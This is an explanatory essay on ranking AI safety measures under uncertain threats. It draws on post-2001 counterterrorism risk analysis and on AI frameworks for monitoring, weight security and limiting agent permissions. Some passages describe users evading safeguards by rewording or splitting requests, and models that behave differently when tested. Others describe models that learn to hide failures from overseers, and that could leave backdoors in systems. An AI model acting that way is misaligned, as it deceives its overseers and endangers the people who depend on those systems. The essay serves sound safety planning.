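# Prioritising AI Safety Measures When Threats Are Uncertain

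## What is being ranked, and why the threats are hard to see

Prioritising AI safety measures means deciding which protections against harm from AI to fund first. The decision-makers are mostly developers of general-purpose AI (models that can write, program and answer questions across many subjects), governments and funders of safety research. None of them has the money, computing power or skilled staff to do everything at once. A threat is an actor with some capability and some intention to cause harm. With AI, decision-makers often cannot tell who that actor is, what a model would add to the actor's abilities, or whether the actor exists. This makes it hard to follow the natural rule of spending most where the threat is greatest.

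### Evaluations, monitoring and weight security

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that affects how dangerous it is. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions, and others have the model probe a practice computer network for weaknesses. In an uplift study, which tests the threat more directly, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do at a task. Uplift is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, above what the attacker could manage without it.

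*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on over 100 experts, describes such studies as rare, expensive and legally restricted, since a realistic test of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon might itself violate a treaty. Researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

An evaluation does not make a model less dangerous by itself, but its result can change how much is spent on other safety measures. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that typically call for stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability the company named in advance. An error in the test can therefore waste money on unnecessary safeguards or leave people exposed to a danger it missed.

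Monitoring means watching a model's use and actions so the developer can detect and stop harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or exceed highly skilled people, and it lists several ways to monitor them. Software can score each exchange for the probability of harm, developers can look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, and staff can read samples by hand. The developer can then restrict users who keep setting off alarms. All this takes computing power and staff time. It can also lead the developer to restrict legitimate users, because a security researcher hunting for a software flaw looks much like a criminal doing the same. Monitoring can prevent misuse only through the developer's own service, and even there Bengio and colleagues note that users sometimes get past safeguards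 by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

Weight security protects the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids by stealing the weights. One basic step is to reduce the number of employees who can access the weights on their own authority. Those employees still have to train and run models, so the developer must build and harden interfaces for them to work through. Much of the burden is therefore engineering time, and probably some slower research.

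The value of each measure depends on the others. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor it. The thief can also strip out the model's trained refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Even excellent weight security does little to prevent misuse if anybody with an account can get the same dangerous help from the service. Shah and colleagues arrange the measures in sequence: evaluations establish whether a model needs protection, monitoring and security close off the two routes to it, and a red team of friendly attackers then checks whether the protection is enough. This makes it hard to rank the measures in a simple list, because the value of the next dollar spent on monitoring depends on what has already gone into security.

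### Why threats are poorly observed

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes states that use contractors, proxies, volunteer networks or commercial tools so that they can plausibly deny involvement. Public figures on attacks are hard to interpret too. Bengio and colleagues quote an industry count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% from the previous year. They judge that AI's contribution to the broader rise in data theft and extortion is limited and probably secondary to other causes, though they allow that some attackers would have been unlikely to act without AI. Recorded attacks can also rise because defenders have become better at noticing them.

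Developers know more about what happens on their own services. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. If the attacker had run an open-weight model offline, no developer would have had records of its use. Monitoring therefore provides evidence about threats as well as helping defend against them, but it covers only attackers who use a monitored service.

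Even when analysts have identified a group, they face two separate unknowns, its capability and its intent. The *Risk Lexicon* of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) lists these as the two elements that analysts commonly consider when they estimate the likelihood of a terrorist attack. DHS reserves the word "threat" for an actor with both, whereas an adversary may have only the intent. The Federation of American Scientists offers the rule of thumb Threat = Intent × Capability, which means that the threat is zero if either factor is zero.

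A long period without attacks does not show whether intent or capability is scarce. Suppose that nobody has yet attacked a city with an engineered pathogen. The people able to do it may not want to, in which case a more helpful model changes little. Or several groups may want to but lack the skill, in which case a model that supplied it could raise the risk soon after its release. The historical record would be the same in both cases. Model evaluations measure only the capability that a model adds, so they cannot show how many people intend to misuse it.

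Serious incidents are also too rare to provide reliable statistics. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to ignorance. Ordinary computer intrusions happen often enough for statistics, but new catastrophic risks from AI have no such history, so uncertainty about them comes mostly from ignorance. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die that has three sides in view, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which Lohn calls Belief, and at most four in six, which is the Plausibility, because all three hidden sides could be stars. An observer going only by the visible sides might instead put the chance at one in three.

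An expert who gives a single probability may have any of these in mind. In one study that Lohn cites, estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI ranged from 0.001 among sceptics to 0.25 in a concerned group. An estimate of 0.25 could reflect firm evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe and three quarters against. It could also reflect almost no evidence, with a weight of 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against and the rest assigned to ignorance. In the second case, whoever holds the budget has a strong reason to look for more information before spending heavily. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts where data are lacking, can expose such differences but cannot replace the missing data on incidents.

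The limited evidence available goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and models have since gone well past that. Several early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested models that were soon replaced by better ones. Testing has also become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in the two.

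Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. One error can be harder to correct than the other. A developer can switch off an unnecessary filter but cannot recall model weights once others have copies. For the most severe harms, Shah and colleagues favour preparing early, because waiting to observe such harms first would be too dangerous. They prioritise risks where they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise, and defer more speculative ones. This ranking rule is debatable, because the risks that are easiest to foresee may not be the largest.

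### Ranking risks and ranking measures

A common tool for setting priorities is the risk matrix, a grid that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. Some developers include one in their safety frameworks. The matrix ranks risks, but setting a budget requires ranking measures by how much harm each one prevents per unit of cost, which DHS calls cost-effectiveness analysis. The two rankings can differ a good deal, since a huge risk belongs at the top of the matrix's ranking even if no affordable measure would reduce it. The usual formula is Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, and the practical question is which of the three terms money can most easily reduce.

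In a small example with invented numbers, a developer can afford only one of two equally priced measures, monitoring or weight security. The developer does not know whether its new model gives attackers real uplift.

If the model provides uplift, the chance of a $1 billion misuse is 20% a year, an expected annual loss of $200 million. If it does not, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $10 million. Monitoring would halve the loss, saving $100 million a year with uplift or $5 million without it. Theft of the weights has a 2% chance each year and would cost $5 billion, an expected annual loss of $100 million whether or not there is uplift. Weight security would cut that loss by 40%, saving $40 million a year.

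| Developer buys | Expected annual loss if uplift is real | Expected annual loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | $300 million | $110 million |
| Monitoring | $200 million | $105 million |
| Weight security | $260 million | $70 million |

A measure's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the probability of uplift is 50%, monitoring saves an expected $52.5 million (half of $100 million plus half of $5 million), which is more than the $40 million from weight security. At 20%, monitoring saves an expected $24 million, which is less. Monitoring has the higher expected value when the probability of uplift is above about 37%.

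Just above that point, the ranking of risks differs from the ranking of measures. At 40% odds of uplift, theft is the greater risk, with an expected loss of $100 million compared with $86 million from misuse. Monitoring is still the better purchase because it prevents half of the expected loss from misuse, saving $43 million, while the measure against theft prevents 40% of the expected loss from theft, saving $40 million.

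Now suppose an evaluation could settle the question of uplift before the developer buys anything. The developer would buy monitoring if uplift were real, saving $100 million, and weight security if it were not, saving $40 million. At even odds, the average saving is $70 million, which is $17.5 million more than the developer can expect from buying monitoring without the evaluation. This difference, called the value of information, is the most the developer should pay for the evaluation. It is $12 million if the chance of uplift is 20%, and it peaks at about $22 million at the tipping point, where the developer has the least reason to prefer one measure over the other.

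Those figures assume a perfect test. If the test missed 30% of real cases of uplift but never raised a false alarm, its value at even odds would fall from $17.5 million to $8.5 million. If it caught fewer than about 42% of real cases, it would be worth nothing, because the developer should buy monitoring whatever the result.

At 20% odds of uplift, the worst-case rule gives a different answer from expected value. It selects the option whose greatest expected loss, over all the possibilities one cannot exclude, is smallest. That loss is $200 million with monitoring and $260 million with weight security, so the rule favours monitoring, even though expected value favours weight security by $16 million a year. The rule needs no probability of uplift, so it suits situations where little is known. But for the same reason, it would still favour monitoring if the odds of uplift were one in a thousand.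 The choice depends entirely on which possibilities the developer agrees to exclude, and a frightening scenario with almost no evidence behind it could take up the whole budget.

### What the example leaves out

Real measures seldom cost the same, and a developer can usually buy some of each. The example also sets the loss from theft at $5 billion in both cases, although a stolen model should do more damage if it gives real uplift. More seriously, the example allows only two possibilities, uplift or no uplift. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI nobody can fully list the harmful events, let alone assign them probabilities. This is as much a problem for the worst-case rule as for expected value, because the rule can guard only against possibilities that somebody has thought of.

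The most serious omission is that attackers can react to how the defender allocates its resources. DHS uses the term "adaptive risk" for dangers that people cause deliberately, because people can change their behaviour in response to countermeasures. Suppose that monitoring leads some would-be misusers to try to steal the weights, and the annual chance of theft rises from 2% to 3%. The expected loss from theft then rises by $50 million, and the benefit of monitoring at even odds falls from $52.5 million to $2.5 million. Other attackers might switch to an open-weight model, where neither measure would apply.

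The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism, partly because of this kind of feedback. The three terms are typically not independent, and a defender who spends money to lower one may raise another.

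## Counterterrorism after 2001: threat, vulnerability and criticality

The formula that the National Academies criticised is much older than its use against terrorism, and was perhaps first applied to floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. By 31 October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, letters containing anthrax had turned up in congressional offices, post offices and newsrooms. The government had planned to spend just under $13 billion on combating terrorism in fiscal 2002 and now looked likely to spend over $50 billion. That day, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, proposed a simpler method to a Senate committee, with three separate assessments that were not multiplied together. *Homeland Security* (Decker, 2001), the GAO's testimony, recommended that agencies assess threats, vulnerabilities and the criticality of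 assets before deciding where to spend the money.

In a threat assessment, analysts list the groups or events that might cause harm and evaluate each by its capability, its intentions and the likely impact of an attack. In a vulnerability assessment, a team of specialists looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. At many military bases, such teams found car parks so close to important buildings that a car bomb could destroy the buildings and kill the people inside. They advised moving the parking further away, which helps regardless of who the attacker is.

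Criticality is how much depends on an asset, regardless of who might attack it. Decker's examples were nuclear power plants, key bridges and major computer networks. The rating can change from hour to hour, since a stadium matters far more when it is full. Assessors also consider what the asset would cost to repair and whether its owner could restore its function another way.

Decker wanted all three assessments because analysts can never know that they have identified every threat, and they have incomplete information about those they have identified. Updating the threat assessment more often would not solve this. A planner who knows which assets matter most, and where they are weak, can still make sensible choices when the threat assessment has missed a threat. The FBI had already run into this problem after agreeing to study chemical and biological terrorism. Its intelligence was so limited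 that it decided to assess the agents terrorists might use, but not the groups that might use them.

Decker gave no rule for cases where the three assessments point to different priorities. One multinational oil company that the GAO had studied used a matrix that put the most important assets facing the most likely scenarios first. The matrix doesn't determine whether a vital bridge that no known group has considered attacking should come before a minor office that a known group has threatened.

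### From three assessments to one score

By 2007 the third assessment, criticality, had changed its meaning. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2007) explained criticality as "the severity of the consequences that may follow a successful attack", and listed the elements of risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence. Consequence differs from criticality because it depends on the attack as well as the asset. A truck bomb and a cut cable, for example, do different amounts of harm to the same power station. Analysts can express consequence in deaths or dollars, so they can calculate an expected loss by multiplying it by the probability that somebody attempts the attack and the probability that the attempt succeeds.

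Multiplying the three terms removed the protection that Decker had wanted. Suppose analysts know of no group interested in a particular dam and put the threat at nearly zero. Three separate lists would still show the dam as critical and vulnerable. When the terms are multiplied, its risk is nearly zero however critical and vulnerable it is, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking. If the analysts have missed a real threat, the effect on the budget is the same as if there were none.

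DHS took several years to settle on calculating risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. In *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007), the Congressional Research Service traced how the method changed by looking at the grants that helped states and cities prepare for attacks.

| Fiscal year | How officials calculated risk | Weights |
|---|---|---|
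| 2002–2003 | Population | None |
| 2004 | Threat + critical infrastructure + population density | Threat 3, infrastructure 6, population 9 |
| 2005 | Threat + vulnerability | Threat 4, infrastructure 6, population 9, mutual aid agreements 1 |
| 2006 | Threat × vulnerability × consequence | Unclear |
| 2007 | Threat × (vulnerability and consequence) | Threat 20%, the rest 80% |

Politics partly determined where the grant money went. The law set aside 40% of state grant money for guaranteed minimums, and in 2004 Wyoming received about $28 per resident while New York received about $4. That year, the 9/11 Commission recommended that Congress allocate the money strictly by risk and vulnerability, and warned against using it as a "pork barrel".

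The 2007 row describes risk as a product, but its weights make more sense in a sum. According to GAO, a city could score up to 100 points, with 20 for threat and 80 for vulnerability and consequence together. In a product, these weights would not change the ranking, because they would scale every city's score by the same factor. In a sum, they would affect the ranking, and a city with no threat points could still score 80. If DHS did add the points, it had restored some of Decker's protection against missed threats while still describing risk as a product.

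### City grants and port security

The city grants came from the Urban Areas Security Initiative. In 2006 DHS estimated each city's risk in two ways. For the first estimate, analysts judged whether an adversary had the intent and the ability to attack certain types of asset, such as chemical plants, dams and airports, by particular methods. For the second, they used general facts about the area, including its population, reports of suspicious incidents and the number of visitors from "countries of interest". The Secretary of Homeland Security then set a cutoff that made 35 urban areas eligible, with 85% of the estimated risk between them. Another 11 areas that had received money in 2005 stayed in the programme although they fell below the cutoff.

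Panels of police officers, firefighters and other professionals scored the projects that each city proposed. DHS sorted the cities into four groups, by higher or lower risk and higher or lower effectiveness, and decided how much each group would get. It then set individual awards with a formula that gave risk two-thirds of the weight and effectiveness one-third. The higher-risk cities received 70% of the money. This was an attempt to rank measures as well as risks, but a rough one, because only one of the panels' criteria, anticipated impact, came close to measuring the harm a project would prevent. The other criteria included fit with state plans, sustainability and regional cooperation.

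In 2007 DHS assessed 168 urban areas with a simpler model. Intelligence agencies sorted the cities into four tiers of threat, using information going back to September 2001, whereas earlier assessments had covered only the previous year. A city could get up to 40 points for its population, 20 for its economy, 15 for nationally important infrastructure, and 5 for military sites, defence industry and border crossings combined. Analysts counted about 2,100 infrastructure assets, and those whose loss could have effects on the scale of Hurricane Katrina counted three times as much as the others.

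DHS treated most of the country as equally vulnerable, reasoning that attackers could move about freely. This was an odd assumption for a programme meant partly to make cities less vulnerable, because a city that spent its grant well would see no change in its score. A heavily protected target would also count as much as an exposed one, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. It added that money for an asset with very low vulnerability may be wasted, even if losing the asset would have grave consequences. It also found no established method for working out how much the grants had reduced risk, although they would total about $12 billion by the end of fiscal 2008.

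GAO was concerned that DHS knew little about how its judgments affected the results in 2006. Officials had to decide how to weight the two kinds of risk, where a city's boundary lay and which data were good enough. Analysts usually test such judgments with a sensitivity analysis, varying each assumption to see whether the ranking changes. DHS told GAO that it had done some of this work, and more in 2007, but provided no documentation.

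The Coast Guard introduced a risk assessment tool for ports in November 2001. By August 2002 it had begun security assessments at major ports, and in 2005 GAO judged it the furthest advanced of three DHS bodies concerned with port security. Even so, the Coast Guard could rank risks only within a port. Local officials might use its scores to choose between protecting a ferry terminal and a fuel depot, but federal officials could not use them to decide which port needed money most. GAO thought better coordination with intelligence agencies would help, because analysts needed models to estimate the relative probability of different attack scenarios.

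The DHS office that awarded port grants had the same difficulty, and it did not always follow its own rankings. In 2004 it drew up a list of recipients based partly on risk, then revised it extensively to favour applicants with fewer other sources of funding.

### Correlations and attackers who respond

Better data would have helped with some of these problems, but critics also objected to the formula itself. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argued that it fails to adjust for correlations among its three terms. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

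Two depots each hold $100 million of goods, and each has a 10% chance of an attempted attack this year. Guards are at the first depot on half of all nights. An attack there succeeds 90% of the time when they are away and 10% of the time when they are present, so its average vulnerability is 50%. An attack on the second depot always has a 60% chance of success. The formula gives an expected loss of $5 million for the first depot and $6 million for the second, so the second ranks higher. But an attacker who watches the first depot will come on an unguarded night and succeed 90% of the time. The expected loss there is then $9 million, which reverses the ranking. The averages were correct, but multiplying them wrongly assumed that the attacker chose a night at random.

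Cox also objected that risks estimated with the formula cannot be added together, and that scores for individual targets cannot identify the best set of defences. Strengthening one of a vault's two doors achieves little if a burglar can use the other. An analyst who scored each door separately would rank both improvements near the bottom, although making both might stop the burglary. One system for Navy facilities scored whole packages of measures, but Cox (2009), in *Improving Risk-Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, warned that such scores can still mislead if they leave out a measure's effects on other sites.

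Cox's alternative is a two-level optimisation. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each affordable set of defences, then chooses the set for which that response does the least harm. Suppose a successful attack would cost $90 million at a central station and $60 million at a suburban one. Suppose also that posting all the guards at one station would make an attack there certain to fail, and that posting a fraction of them would cut the chance of success by that fraction. If the defender follows the ranking and sends every guard to the central station, the attacker goes to the suburban one and does $60 million of damage. With 60% of the guards at the central station and 40% at the suburban one, the expected damage is $36 million wherever the attacker goes, and moving any guard would increase the expected damage at the station that guard left.

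This attacker is an adaptive adversary, who changes plans after learning how the defender has allocated its resources. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that a forecast can become wrong because such an attacker learns of it. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and carries out the third. Because of the ranking, the attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure which attack would work, might choose whichever one the defender's analysis rated most likely to succeed, so that even a random ranking would come true.

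### Two plans and a defender with one budget

Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker cares only about the chance of success, which these preparations do not affect.

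In a standard analysis, the attacker picks B because 60% is better than 30%, so the whole budget should go on B. This is correct if the attacker cannot learn more. Guarding B saves an expected 540,000 lives (60% of 900,000), while splitting the budget saves 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out for certain whether plan B would work before choosing. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker turns to plan A, which works 30% of the time. Spending the whole budget on guarding B still saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves 480,000 when the attacker uses B (60% of 800,000) and another 96,000 when the attacker falls back on A (40% × 30% × 800,000), for a total of 576,000. Splitting is now the better choice, even though plan B is still the more likely attack.

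The attacker's research has this effect only if it might change which plan the attacker chooses. If an investigation could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B whatever the findings, and the defender should guard B.

A third possibility is that the attacker can investigate both plans fully. Brown and Cox assume that the attacker uses A if both would work. The chance of an attack is 30% with A and 42% with B. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither plan would work and the attacker does not attack. Brown and Cox's figures give the following expected deaths.

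| Defender's choice | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker can investigate B | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Guard B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out cannot say which column applies. The probabilities of attack by A and by B might be 0% and 100%, 40% and 60%, or 30% and 42%. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows. They recommend making a robust choice by applying the worst-case rule to this set. Guarding B could result in 342,000 deaths and guarding A in 612,000, whereas splitting the budget never results in more than 144,000.

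The uncertainty set includes only possibilities consistent with what the defender knows, which partly addresses the complaint that a worst-case rule lets any frightening story determine how the budget is spent. This example has three such possibilities. Real defenders would have to list many more, and could still leave something out.

If the attacker can learn nothing, the robust choice of splitting the budget leads to 60,000 more deaths than guarding B. A defender who thinks only the first two columns are possible and wants to minimise expected deaths should split only if the chance that the attacker can investigate B is above 62.5%. The robust rule is to split whatever that chance is.

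On Brown and Cox's numbers, an undefended country would expect 720,000 deaths from an attacker who can investigate both plans, compared with 600,000 from one who has learned nothing. Investigating both plans lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack that takes place then succeeds. Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because only then might there be no attack, but their numbers do not support this.

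Past attacks can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox imagine a record of two types of attack by two groups, one elite and one ordinary.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

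Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. But the defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that the country is four times as vulnerable to type A. Type A looks more dangerous in that row because the elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks. If the defender strengthens protection against type A and both groups switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

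The example is a little contrived, because it does not explain why elite attackers who knew that type B worked better chose type A a thousand times and type B only eleven. Perhaps type A was cheaper or did more damage, in which case a switch to type B might be less harmful than the success rates suggest. The example still shows that a past success rate reflects who attacked as well as how strong the defences were, and that a single vulnerability figure cannot separate the two.

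### The case for keeping the probabilities

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also said that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure.

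This has considerable merit, because an official who has to compare 168 cities before a deadline cannot build a detailed model of every possible attacker, and even a crude estimate of expected loss would show that some places need far more attention than others. The two-plan example is also a weaker objection to using probabilities than it first appears. The analyst in it goes wrong by treating the attacker's choice as settled. An analyst who assigned a probability to the attacker's research would get the 576,000 lives from an ordinary expected-value calculation. Brown and Cox accept that a decision tree or game tree can represent what an attacker might learn. They object to skipping that step and asking experts directly for the probability of an attack.

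Game models also depend on uncertain inputs. In the example of the two stations, dividing the guards 60 to 40 is best if the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the attacker wants only to succeed, the defender can do better by posting just over half the guards at the central station. The attacker then chooses the suburban station, where the expected loss is a little over $30 million. But if the defender is wrong and the attacker wants to do the most damage, the attacker goes to the central station and the expected loss is nearly $45 million. The defender therefore has to estimate what the attacker wants, and intelligence about that may be no better than intelligence about the probability of an attack.

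Ezell and a co-author replied in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is true, but analysts can still estimate how likely the attacker is to have such knowledge. The disagreement is about whether that estimate would be good enough to use.

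Brown and Cox had grounds for doubt, citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which they read as showing that experts do slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what other nations, combatants and leaders will do. Ezell pointed to a military system for predicting crises whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which reported that a naive model could come close to those figures by relying largely on what had happened in the previous period. Such a model scores well because most places stay as they are, but it misses every new outbreak of conflict, which a defender deciding where to spend money needs to know about. However, none of this evidence concerned DHS's own estimates, and poor forecasts of what people will do should also lower confidence in models of what they want.

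Ezell's other main complaint was that toy examples do not prove that the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can produce bad advice, not how often it does or whether another method would do better. There is some evidence that the alternatives are practical. The National Academies reported that students on an introductory course at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Brown worked, had used public data and ordinary office software to complete more than 100 studies of power grids, railways, water supplies and other networks. The committee urged DHS to draw on this experience, although completing the studies does not show that they prevented any harm.

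### What reviewers found in practice

The National Academies committee that examined DHS's methods in 2010 accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organise information. But it found only the natural disaster models adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the other methods gave valid and reliable results. Flood and earthquake analysts can compare their predictions with what later happens, though even in these mature fields an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten is not unusual. Terrorism analysts had far fewer events to learn from, and many of their models were harder to check.

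By then the grant formula was again based mostly on population. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that ran the grants, still set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant because it had neither the staff nor the time to assess them individually. Threat made up 20% of the score in most programmes and 10% in some others, where FEMA had lowered it to make the rankings depend less on assumptions about threats. This is close to Decker's reasoning in 2001, except that FEMA had also dropped the vulnerability assessment. The committee recommended that FEMA say openly that population density was the main factor and have outside experts review the weights, but did not tell it to stop relying on population.

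One DHS method suffered from false precision. It combined expert ratings of fences, gates, guards and other protections into an index for a whole district. In an illustration for downtown Chicago, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, which DHS presented as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether the 31% referred to expected deaths, expected losses or something else. It also noted that if the figures were accurate only to within 20%, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after them, which would mean the district had become less secure.

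The Department of Health and Human Services, which had to prepare the country's medical response, declined to rely on the results of a model of biological attacks for a more practical reason. It had received a written report without the software or the main data, so its staff could not change the assumptions and see how the results changed. They wanted, for example, to group all the attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe, because the same preparations would work for many different agents. A ranking of agents by risk was much less useful for this than knowing which preparations would cover the most cases.

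The committee also looked at a tool that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey used to compare risks to its facilities. The contractors said they had validated it by checking whether experts found the results counterintuitive and adjusting the model when they did. Experts can't learn anything from a model corrected in this way. Yet one successful use of the tool began when DHS helped the Port Authority simulate a bomb explosion at one of its facilities and they found that the damage could be worse than the Port Authority's engineers had judged. The analysts then estimated how much various combinations of reinforcement and physical security would reduce the risk, and the Port Authority's leaders chose one that they could afford. Since all the options were defences against the same bomb, the probability of an attack mattered for how much to spend but made little difference to which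 option was best.

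## Applying the formula when the AI system may itself be the threat

A company that has to protect an AI model from thieves may also have to protect itself from the model, whereas counterterrorism analysts could assume that the attacker and the asset were separate. Two attempts to apply security planning to AI handle this problem in nearly opposite ways. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists kept the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence but broadened each term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) does not estimate the threat and considers only where a system operates and what it can do there.

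### Filling in the three terms

The Federation of American Scientists drew on workshops with over 300 participants about AI in biology, computer security, nuclear weapons and the armed forces. It lists states, criminals, terrorists and others who might misuse AI as threats, and judges that AI mostly strengthens the tools they already have. Its vulnerabilities include weaknesses in institutions as well as machines. For example, an enemy might corrupt a military model's training data, or a rushed officer might accept the model's advice without checking it. It describes consequences by their size, their duration and how deeply they affect political and economic life.

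It then sets out five "pillars" of policy on a foundation of government capacity, and maps each onto the formula.

| Policy | Examples | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity (the foundation) | Technical staff, access to models | All three terms |
| Testing and early warning | Tests tied to particular threats, tracking of AI progress | Uncertainty about all three |
| Technical controls | Limits on advanced chips, weight security | Threat and vulnerability |
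| Rules for deployment | Human control, audit logs, incident reports | Vulnerability and consequence |
| Defensive advantage | Early access for defenders, staged releases | Threat and vulnerability |
| Resilience | Backups, public health, crisis planning | Consequence |

This is a good check for gaps, but it doesn't rank the policies. The full version has an entry for every policy under every term but gives no costs or amounts, so a government that could afford only two of the six policies couldn't use it to choose which two.

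The federation's priorities depend on which view of AI's future is right. If AI is overhyped, the federation would put careful purchasing and evidence-gathering first. If AI is powerful but manageable, the main task is to test and supervise it as it spreads. If AI is becoming autonomous and hard to control, measuring how far it has automated its own development becomes an important early warning. The federation does not say how likely each view is, but it calls basic network security, backups and recovery planning "no-regrets" investments. It also considers vulnerability to be often the term that defenders can change most directly. Both points are close to Decker's advice in 2001.

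### When a weakness creates the threat

The Federation of American Scientists argues that with advanced AI, a vulnerability could itself produce the threat, and it traces how this might happen through training, testing and deployment.

Developers train a model towards a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as high ratings from the people who judge its answers. A capable model may therefore learn to win approval rather than to be accurate. Tests may not reveal this, because a model that can recognise a test may learn which failures its overseers tend to miss, and training would then reward it for hiding those failures. A customer then gives the model tools, passwords and access to data, because it is of little use without them.

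A badly trained model that can only answer questions can do only limited damage. With broad access, the same model could act like a malicious employee, exploiting other weaknesses or creating new ones by leaving backdoors in important systems.

When the AI system may itself be the threat, it is easy to count a safeguard twice. Suppose an analyst estimates that tighter access controls would halve the chance of an AI agent attempting something harmful, and also halve the chance of an attempt succeeding. The formula then gives a 75% fall in risk. If both estimates refer to the same blocked actions, the true fall is 50%.

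### Ranking deployments without a threat estimate

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would have preferred to start from a system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). They set both aside because researchers do not agree on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, what simpler capabilities make these up, or at what level they become dangerous.

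Assessors look at three things outside the model. The deployment context is the system's job and the setting in which it does that job. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. Permissions determine how it may use them. Assessors ask whether the context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military work or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They then remove every affordance the job does not require, consider what harm the remaining ones could do, and cut permissions to the minimum.

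Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to plan repairs to its pumps. The context is high-stakes, since hospitals and fire crews depend on the water. A failure could also spread, because the software that controls chemical treatment uses the same repair calendar to work out which pumps are running.

| Affordance | Needed for the job? | Harm it could allow | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Yes | Leaking details of the network | Read only |
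| Repair calendar | Yes | Cancelling an urgent repair | An engineer approves changes at major stations |
| Parts ordering | Yes | Wasting money | Orders up to $2,000 |
| Staff email | No | Misleading engineers | None |
| Pump controls | No | Cutting off the water | None |

This is very close to an assessment of criticality and vulnerability. The context shows how much depends on the system, whatever might go wrong with it, and the affordances and permissions show where harm could get through. Nobody has estimated the chance that the agent will misbehave. Removing the agent's access to the pump controls is like moving car parks away from military buildings, which helped protect the buildings no matter who the attacker was.

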